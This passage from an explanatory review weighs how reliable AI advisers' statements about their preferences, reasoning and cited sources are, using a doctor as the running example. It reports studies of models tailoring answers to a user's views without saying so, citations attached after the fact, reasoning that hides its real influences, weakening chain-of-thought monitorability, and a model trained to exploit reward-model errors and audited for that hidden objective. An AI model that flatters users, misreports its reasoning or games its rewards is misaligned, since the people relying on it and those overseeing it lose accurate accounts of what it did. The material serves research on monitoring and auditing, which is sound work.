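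## What AI systems say about their preferences and sources

Such a test takes time, but a language model will answer questions about itself in seconds. The doctor could ask how it weighs a missed infection against an unnecessary treatment, why it recommended treating this patient, and which records it used. Researchers have checked such answers against the models' choices, against influences the researchers planted in the question, and against the documents the models cite.

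### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is one that a system reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one inferred from its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 language models for 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. To get stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should take priority, covering every pair of values and wording the question five ways. To get revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values it was labelled with and a loss for the other action's values.

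Each method ranks the 16 values, and Mahajan and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the questions about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could give neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

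The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values, and Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. This removes forced guesses between values that the model barely distinguishes, so the remaining answers reflect its stronger priorities. But in the dilemmas, it can also remove nearly all the data. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models answered almost every dilemma neutrally, so any ranking would come from a handful of choices. A correlation near zero may then result only from having too few choices to rank the values.

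The size of the gap therefore depends on which answers the researchers allow. The dilemmas are also an imprecise measure, because several values can support the same action. For example, an action that supports both truthfulness and protection counts as a win for truthfulness even if the model chose it because of protection.

A doctor's situation is closest to the version with the best agreement between stated priorities and choices. She can let the adviser say "it depends" when she asks about its priorities, but it has to recommend either "treat" or "don't treat". About half or more of her questions about priorities would then get no definite answer. She also couldn't rely on telling the model to follow the priorities it stated. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions, agreement often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models.

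### Reported and actual risk-taking

None of the 16 values is a risk preference. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied risk directly in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-reports with a personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks, and behaviour with two games. In one game, each pump of a balloon earns the player more but may burst it. In the other, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some bring a loss.

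They then altered the models' internal activity, applying the same change while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game. Changes derived from descriptions of risk-loving people or personality profiles clearly shifted self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly shifted behaviour in none of 40. Changes derived from a model's own riskier and safer choices shifted behaviour in all 16 comparisons and had weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports.

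Kocielnik and colleagues combined one change of each kind to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of the combinations designed to do it.

The experiment shows that a model's description of its risk-taking can change while its risk-taking stays the same. A vendor could therefore, perhaps unknowingly, train an adviser to sound careful without making its recommendations more careful. The models were small and artificially altered, so the experiment doesn't show that an unaltered model misdescribes itself.

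In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models compared pairs of outcomes, and a single ranking for each model and topic correctly predicted 94% of the comparisons held back for testing. But those comparisons are also answers to questions, so their consistency alone doesn't show that the same ranking guides a model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Self-description after fine-tuning

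Better evidence of self-knowledge comes from models that researchers trained to have particular preferences. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, then asked the models to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one question asked how the model would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking". The preference came from the fine-tuning examples, so the model could not have copied its answer from a description in its original training data. Nothing in the conversation revealed the preference either.

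A broad tendency like this has only a few plausible descriptions, so a model could guess the right one. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

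They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate each model's actual weights, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and −0.01.

This baseline largely rules out ordinary training data and common sense as explanations. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what most people want would not help. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported the weights in the same conversation.

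Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest the researchers know of in people, about 0.80.

A correlation is hard to apply to a single answer. Suppose a user wants to know only whether a weight is positive or negative. If reported and actual weights followed bell curves centred on zero, their signs would agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. The weights only roughly follow bell curves, so the last two columns below are approximate. The last column shows how much a report would multiply the odds that a weight has the reported sign, for a user who initially thought both signs equally likely.

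| Version of GPT-4o | Correlation | Sign reported correctly | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 53% | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 68% | 2.1 |
| Also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 77% | 3.3 |

Even the best of these reports would be weaker evidence than the doctor's blood test, which multiplied the odds of infection by four.

### Self-access and common sense

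Researchers disagree about whether the fine-tuned models are introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* claims that Betley and colleagues' result requires access to the model's own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about both experiments, because training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model inspecting how it decides. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a report shows introspection in a strong sense only if the model could not have produced the report from the input alone and the model represents its own internal states as such. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls on the first condition, but accurate reports alone can't establish the second.

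A doctor has little reason to care how an adviser produces an accurate report of its preferences, but a report based on common sense will be least accurate when those preferences are unusual, which is when she most needs it. If most doctors would treat at a 20% chance of infection, a model can give "about 20%" as its own threshold because it was trained on medical textbooks. It would give the same answer if its vendor had accidentally trained it to recommend treatment at 5%.

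Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation for accurate reports when a model already had the preferences it describes. Plunkett and colleagues also tested their models on 100 new characters for which they had not trained any preferences. Before any training on reports, the correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, nearly as high as for the random weights. For these new characters, however, a model could use the same general knowledge to guess both what a character wants and how much each attribute matters. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests this explanation for models that describe their preferences better than chance without any fine-tuning on preferences.

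The same paper followed a 32-billion-parameter model as it learned randomly generated preferences. An early version already chose well but could not report its preferences faithfully. After more training on choices alone, its faithfulness score reached 0.83, while its choice score rose only modestly, to 0.92. A model can thus act well on its preferences before it can describe them accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) likewise calls models' awareness of their learned behaviours unreliable without training, and trains them to report those behaviours.

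### Whether written reasons name what changed the answer

Even if a model can't state its general preferences, it might give the right reason for a particular recommendation. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer more often than it would by chance, the hint has influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

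Chen, Benton and colleagues applied this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the models' reasoning sometimes omits the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to open-weight reasoning models from several developers. It puts various kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions, including some hidden in metadata.

Real influences on advice are seldom so obvious. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about what a user believes or how much they know. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether the user is liberal or conservative. The planted information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that searches the user's email, and was either summarized plainly or left for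 the model to infer from raw material.

Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, including the 2026 releases DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. For answers that took the user's side, they checked whether the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the user's views, because it can mention them without stating that the model acted on them.

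All 15 models admitted tailoring less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All 15 also admitted tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference. The rates depend on which language model judged the reasoning. With a second judge, they were higher for every model, but the main differences remained.

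Some of these answers may not have been tailored. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the planted information, but the model could still pick the user's side by coincidence. Answers took the user's side 58% of the time when the message stated the preference and 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's results. If information from tools influences models less, a larger share of the matches in the tool cases are coincidences, in which the model had no influence to disclose. This could explain part of the gap.

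The finding matters to the doctor because an AI system connected to hospital records gets her notes through a tool. Suppose her note says she suspects an infection, and this makes the system more likely to recommend treatment. If the system cites only the fever and the blood test in its reasoning, she may count her own suspicion twice. Gema and colleagues tested opinions and levels of expertise, so it is still unknown whether the finding applies to diagnoses.

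Asking models for their sources did not reliably make them disclose what shaped their answers. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute all relevant information and say how it shaped the answer. They then measured how often an answer took the user's side without acknowledging this in the reasoning. The gap in this rate between information from tools and information in the user's message shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models acknowledged the influence of the user's message less often. More reasoning reduced unacknowledged tailoring in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models but did not detectably reduce it in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

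Reading the reasoning also did little to help detect tailored answers. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rate how far each answer was tailored to the user. When it saw both the conversation and the reasoning, it rated an answer that followed the planted preference above one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reasoning raised this rate by only one to two percentage points when the information was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from tools.

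### Reasoning in the newest closed models

Gema and colleagues tested only open-weight models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers report about the leading closed models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It can also do more tasks without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that the reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

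The companies use different tests, so we can't rank their models from these statements. The statements also concern oversight of harmful behaviour more than everyday advice. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with more control over its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to hide anything. But the reports give no reason to assume that newer models explain themselves more faithfully.

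Tests with planted hints also detect only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model justifies an answer it has already reached. Davies and Bearman describe two others. In the first, the model needs to write something to compute its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. In the second, the exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Researchers test for the first by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as expected, and for the second by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. None of the three companies publishes results from a full set of such tests.

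By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 frontier models and concludes that their explanations help to predict their behaviour. But an explanation can help with prediction and still omit an influence. For example, an AI that cites "the fever and the blood test" may help a doctor predict its advice for most patients without disclosing that her own note also influenced it.

### Cited sources

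The doctor can open a cited document and check whether it supports the claim, but that won't show her whether the answer came from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually relied on the document. Even a system that looks up documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a faithful citation as one whose document causally influenced the statement.

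The doctor needs correct citations to judge whether a claim is true, but to estimate how much the adviser's information overlaps with her own, she needs faithful citations, meaning ones that name the sources the adviser actually used. If the adviser relied on her note but cites a published trial she has never read, the citation may be correct, but she will still overestimate how much new evidence the advice contains.

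*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. In reports by the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% of the claims for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 14. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, at 54%.

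Raising the limit on search tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, so a reader who checked only whether they opened would not have noticed the decline.

These figures may be too pessimistic. A language model calibrated against human review checked the claims and marked uncertain cases as unsupported. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the method also applied it to all the preceding sentences without citations, including any it was not meant to support. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues report a total of 130 queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

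Other tests give very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark, based on tasks from real use, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower score doesn't show that citations got worse, and a user can't apply an accuracy figure from one kind of task to another.

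### Whether the answer came from the cited source

Faithfulness needs a different test, because a document can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary.

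The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth based on web pages. Without the pasted words, the model never cited the altered passage for the claim. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents' citations were no more faithful, which makes sense because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

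Wallat and colleagues, who devised this kind of test, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two results are not directly comparable. Khan and Bhuyan criticise that filter because a model often repeats its own words even when nothing is planted. The same four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of such answers.

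Neither result gives the true share of unfaithful citations. The measured rate could be too high because the pasted words did make the cartoon passage mention Heath Ledger, so citing it was not entirely baseless. The rate could also be too low, since the test misses a model that answers from memory and always attaches the best matching passage. Khan and Bhuyan's models all had 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might be harder to mislead with four words.

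The doctor could instead ask whether an answer came from the documents or from training. One study that Singh and colleagues re-examined gave models false statements about facts they knew, such as the capital of France. The researchers used measurements from inside each model to determine whether the known fact or the false statement had more influence. They sorted the cases into three groups and had the models predict the groups from examples. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", and was right 50% to 57% of the time. The models' accuracy is therefore not evidence that they can tell which source they relied on.

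### The value of an unchecked answer

The value of an AI adviser's self-report as evidence depends on how much more often the system gives that answer when it is true than when it is false. By this measure, when Basu's models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's wishes, those reports were almost worthless as evidence. Reports of trained-in weights were stronger evidence, roughly doubling the odds that they were true, but only in an experiment that measured their accuracy. Users of ordinary products have no such measurement. They can reasonably treat a product's statements about itself as suggestions to test, but should not change how much weight they give its advice because of those statements alone.

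The doctor can check a threshold the adviser states by presenting hypothetical patients in new conversations, where the adviser can't see its earlier claim. She can check a broader description by writing down what it implies for ten varied cases before presenting them to the adviser. A description that gets each case right 70% of the time would get all ten right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

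The AI's stated reasons and citations also need to be tested by comparison. If she suspects that her note influenced the advice, she can remove her opinion from it and ask again several times. For a citation, she should first open the document and read the relevant passage, which takes a minute and catches the most common fault. She can then remove the document and ask again to test whether the answer depended on it. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have answered from memory or found the same fact in another record, and she can't tell which.

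A vendor could also give copies of its model known preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and publish how accurately the copies report those preferences. Training on accurate reports might also help. For preferences GPT-4o already had, it raised the correlation between reported and actual preferences from 0.46 to 0.71. But the same kind of training could teach a model to give reassuring but false answers, so an outside evaluator would need to compare the model's reports with its choices.

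## Tracing sources and preferences inside a model

Context attribution means finding the parts of a model's input that led to a particular answer. A doctor does a simple version of this when she removes her note from the record and asks the AI adviser again. Researchers have developed more systematic versions, as well as ways to trace an answer to the training data and to find preferences in the numbers a model computes. None of these methods depends on the model's own description of itself.

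### Removing documents and measuring the effect

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) automates the doctor's test. The model first answers with its full input. The method then repeatedly deletes random sets of sentences or documents and computes the probability that the model would give the same answer without them. It converts these probabilities into log-odds and fits a formula that predicts them by adding up the weights of the remaining sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that such sums often predict the effect of deletions well.

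An answer usually depends on only a few sources, so ContextCite favours formulas in which most weights are zero. This reduces the number of deletions it needs. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences, while deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

A source can have a high weight without supporting the answer. If the adviser misreads a laboratory report, no document supports its claim, but deleting the report would still change the answer. The method can also reveal instructions that attackers plant in a document to control the advice. When such attacks succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in about 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 85% to 90% for Phi-3-mini, another small open-weight model.

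Low weights are harder to interpret. When given an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama-3-8B correctly named his party, but no part of the article had a weight above 0.04. By comparison, the highest-weighted sentence for one news summary had a weight of 34.3. The model's answer about Askin may have come from its training data, or the article may have mentioned his party so often that deleting any one part made little difference.

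### Two copies of the same result

Suppose the adviser reads a blood test result in a laboratory report, the same result in a nurse's note, and an old scan. Without any of them, its log-odds of answering "treat" are −2. The blood test result adds 3, whether it appears in one document or both, and the scan adds 1.

| Documents left in the input | Log-odds of "treat" | Probability of "treat" |
|---|---|---|
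| All three | 2 | 88% |
| Nurse's note and scan | 2 | 88% |
| Laboratory report and scan | 2 | 88% |
| Laboratory report and nurse's note | 1 | 73% |
| Laboratory report only | 1 | 73% |
| Nurse's note only | 1 | 73% |
| Scan only | −1 | 27% |
| None | −2 | 12% |

Removing just one copy of the blood test doesn't change the advice, so a method that removes one document at a time gives each copy a score of 0 and the scan a score of 1. A doctor who has read the blood test but not the scan would conclude from these scores that the advice is based only on evidence she hasn't seen, and would therefore count the blood test twice.

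A formula fitted to all eight combinations does better. Adding the laboratory report raises the log-odds by 3 when the nurse's note is missing and by 0 when it is present, so the report gets the average, 1.5. The note also gets 1.5, and the scan gets 1. (ContextCite's bias toward zero weights would shrink these slightly.) The weights of the two copies add up to the correct 3, but this works only for two copies. If there were five, each would matter only when the other four were missing, which happens in one combination out of 16. Each copy would get a weight of 0.19, and all five together would get 0.94, less than the scan.

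Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that long documents often repeat facts. For about a fifth of the questions in one set, the document contained a second copy of a necessary fact outside the place the question writers had marked as its source. For questions about financial reports, the figure was 14 out of 26. When they ran ContextCite on documents with copies, the marked source received about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does.

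The researchers also hid passages from four models. Among correct answers to questions with copies, between 41% (for GPT-6.1 Sol) and 56% stayed correct when the researchers hid the marked source but did not when they hid every copy. Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy. The results show that removing one passage can easily mislead, but they don't show how often it would do so with hospital records.

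The doctor should therefore remove every copy. Removal can't show whether the adviser read the laboratory report or the nurse's note, but she only needs to know whether its advice depends on a result she has already used. Finding all the copies is harder. A search for the figure itself found 88% of the pages that Yuan and colleagues had identified as containing copies, but three quarters of the pages it flagged were false matches, because a number such as 41% can appear in many contexts. Having a model check each candidate removed many of the false matches, but left only about half of the copies found.

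### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Even if the doctor deletes every copy of a fact, the model may give the same answer from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the fact instead of deleting it. They replaced a figure, usually a year, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. The model took its answer from the passages if it gave the new figure, and from memory if it gave the old one.

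Six small open-weight models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases this test could decide. The four with at least 3 billion parameters still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these remembered claims.

The measured rate depends on how believable the false year is. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of cases, this model reported the false year but added that the source seemed wrong. An early version of the procedure left the true year in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates, so the researchers corrected it.

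Deletion was poor at identifying the remembered claims. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, ContextCite ranked them correctly 50.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing. It was designed to measure how much a source contributes to an answer, and a passage can contribute little even when the model took the answer from it.

A better method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed figure with and without the passages, and was right about 79% of the time on average. But it mainly detects whether a model can answer without the passages, not whether it used them. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the answers without the passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method is not accurate enough to flag claims to users.

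The doctor can still use substitution herself if the system lets her edit its input. In a test copy of the record, she could change the blood test result from abnormal to normal wherever it appears, then ask again several times. If the recommendation changes, it depends on that result. The new value should be plausible, and the rest of the record should not contradict it.

Substitution works with closed models, but ContextCite needs the probability of a particular answer, which the leading closed models don't reveal, according to Abbas and colleagues. A user could estimate that probability by counting repeated answers, but this takes many queries. In the example with three documents, removing the scan lowers the chance of "treat" from 88% to 73%. The user would need about 54 answers with the scan and 54 without it for the expected drop to be twice its standard error. A hospital could collect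 that many when evaluating a product, but a doctor with a patient waiting could not. Developers can reduce the computation by running the deletions on a smaller stand-in model, although *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores.

### Text matches in the training data

Editing the input doesn't reveal what a model learned in training, which may overlap with what the doctor learned in hers.

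*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for a model's exact words in its training data. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur in the data, keeps those made up of the most unusual words, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no specialised AI chips.

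The search also requires the model's full training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, but many developers keep theirs private. Some of them publish summaries, but these can't be used to search the data for exact words.

A training document that contains the same words as a model's answer did not necessarily cause that answer. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system found documents with the same words. The model could have learned this from any of them, or from pages that phrase it differently. If one matching page had been missing from the training data, the answer would probably have been the same. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

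Searching for exact words also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short ones that many documents share, so the true source often no longer ranked first. A match can still be a useful clue for the doctor. If the advice repeats an unusual sentence from a guideline she knows, she has reason to suspect that the AI's general medical knowledge overlaps with hers.

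### Influence estimates

Influence estimates address the causal question directly. They ask how an answer would change if a particular example had been absent from the training data. Retraining the model without the example would settle the matter, but it costs far too much for large models. Researchers therefore approximate the effect with

influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where d is the training example, q is the question with its answer, and L is the model's error on each. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would change that error. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place.

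For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the average of its four training examples, 10, 10, 10 and 20, which is 12.5. To estimate the effect of leaving out the 20, the method divides its distance from the average, 7.5, by the number of examples, 4. This predicts that the parameter will fall by about 1.9. The remaining numbers average 10, so the parameter actually falls by 2.5, in the predicted direction but by more than estimated. The error shrinks with more examples, but in a language model H is so large that researchers have to approximate it too.

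Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested methods for tracing what a model has learned to its training documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents that taught invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew where the model had learned each fact. When a single document taught each fact, a standard method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of those documents. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

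Part of the cause is redundancy, as in the example with two copies of a blood test. Removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact changes little. The methods also averaged over every word in a document, although only a few words carried the fact. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the methods scored only the most relevant words and no longer gave less weight to words the model predicted confidently.

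These gains come from invented facts with distinctive names, which even a keyword search found easily. For language models more generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing data or changing its weight.

Influence estimates also require more access than text matching, because they need the model's parameters as well as its training data. A hospital that rents access to a closed model therefore can't use them. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens of data. A developer could more realistically apply them to fine-tuning examples, perhaps to find the ones that made an adviser more cautious.

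### Probes and steering for risk attitude

Researchers can look for a risk preference at earlier stages of a model's computation than the logits, which Buchanan and Foster treated as utilities. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, that predicts something such as the strength of the model's preference for a gamble. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs, to see whether its answer changes.

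Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used both techniques on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They first measured which gambles the model preferred. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. In each of 3,000 rounds, the model chose between two gambles, and the one it chose went on to the next round against a new random gamble. Gambles that the model picks more often stay in the comparison longer. For example, if it picks one gamble over another three times out of four, the first should be the chosen gamble three times as often as the second in the long run.

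Next, the researchers asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They fitted a formula that predicted the measured preferences from those activations, and used the formula's weights as the steering direction.

They then added this direction while the model made new choices, such as between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding it made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction based on the sure amounts that the model treated as equivalent to each gamble also shifted its choices.

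For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built another direction from the difference between the model's activations for words like "danger" and words like "safety". It hardly affected the model's choices, but it changed how risky the model rated 150 everyday activities, such as bungee jumping. When the researchers steered towards caution, it changed these ratings more than the direction based on sure amounts did. A direction can therefore change a model's risk ratings with little effect on its choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar split when they steered models with descriptions of personality.

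### Directions that predict and directions that drive

A probe can predict a model's choices from activations that have no effect on them. Suppose an adviser recommends treatment based only on its estimate of the chance of infection, but one of its activations also tracks the length of the patient's notes. Sicker patients tend to have longer notes, so a probe that reads this activation will predict "treat" fairly well. Steering would reveal that changing the activation doesn't change the recommendation.

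Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's choices, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Strong enough steering may work in a way that never occurs in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues scaled each direction to length one and multiplied it by up to 900. They also chose the layer where the strongest steering had the largest effect on the same four gambles they report results for, so the effect in that layer could be smaller on new gambles.

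The two directions that worked also differed from each other, with a correlation of 0.64 in one of the last layers and −0.63 in the first layer. The experiment therefore didn't identify one setting inside the model that could be called its risk preference.

It is also unclear whether the steering changed risk aversion in particular. The formula predicted how attractive a gamble was, which depends on its average payoff as well as its risk, so adding the direction may have made every gamble look better. Testing it on pairs of gambles with the same average payoff but different risks would help separate these explanations. In the sample prompt, the risky gamble is also option A, so a push towards the letter "A" would look like risk-seeking. Swapping the options would be an easy check, though such a push couldn't explain the changed ratings of everyday activities.

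A vendor could use steering to build a caution setting for an adviser, but a doctor would not know what a multiplier of 900 meant. Someone would still have to measure the probability of infection at which the steered model switches to "treat", and check that the steering had not made its medical reasoning worse.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Zhu and colleagues knew which preference they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Documents in the training data described these supposed errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model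 for exploiting some of the errors, and it began to exploit others too. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three with access to its parameters and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including questioning the model, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret.

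A hospital that uses a closed model has about the same access as the fourth team. But one failure doesn't prove that questions alone can never reveal an objective. The contest also doesn't show how much the parameters and the training data each helped, because the three successful teams had both. The training data may have made the search unusually easy because they included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might not include such documents.

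### Closed models, changing contexts and missing answers

Vendors of closed models could run probes and audits themselves or let outside investigators do so. Investigators would still need to check the results in the situations where people use the adviser. Buchanan and Foster's estimates for Gemma 2 9B, the model that Zhu and colleagues steered, varied with the prompt, so a direction found with one prompt may work differently with another.

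The adviser's role could also matter. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to choose gambles for itself, but some of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were more cautious when choosing for a human. Someone who had trained a probe on an adviser's answers as the treating physician would also have to test it on the adviser's answers as the insurer.

Researchers who plant a preference in a model can test whether a method finds it. They can't test a method this way on an ordinary model, because they don't know its preferences in advance. They can't use the developer's intentions instead, because training can produce preferences that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues suggest that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found, such as a strong dislike of tasks from the real estate industry. A method that finds planted preferences may also miss ones that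 arose in other ways.

The remaining step is to check whether an internal measurement predicts new behaviour. If a vendor uses a probe to report its adviser's decision threshold, a hospital should test that figure on hypothetical patients, as it would test a threshold the adviser stated. If the test results differ from the reported figure, the hospital should go by the test.

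## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

A measured threshold, or any other fact about an adviser, helps the doctor only if she adjusts the weight she gives the advice by roughly the right amount. To test whether people do this, researchers give them AI advice, tell some of them a fact about the adviser, and compare their decisions. In some experiments, people learn that someone profits from the advice or that it contains advertising. In others, they learn whether an AI wrote it, or why the AI recommends what it does.

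### Disclosing a financial interest

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,300 online participants saved part of an experimental income in an index fund for six periods. They first fixed the size of their payments, up to 100 units each, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per payment plus 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per payment plus 3% of the final value.

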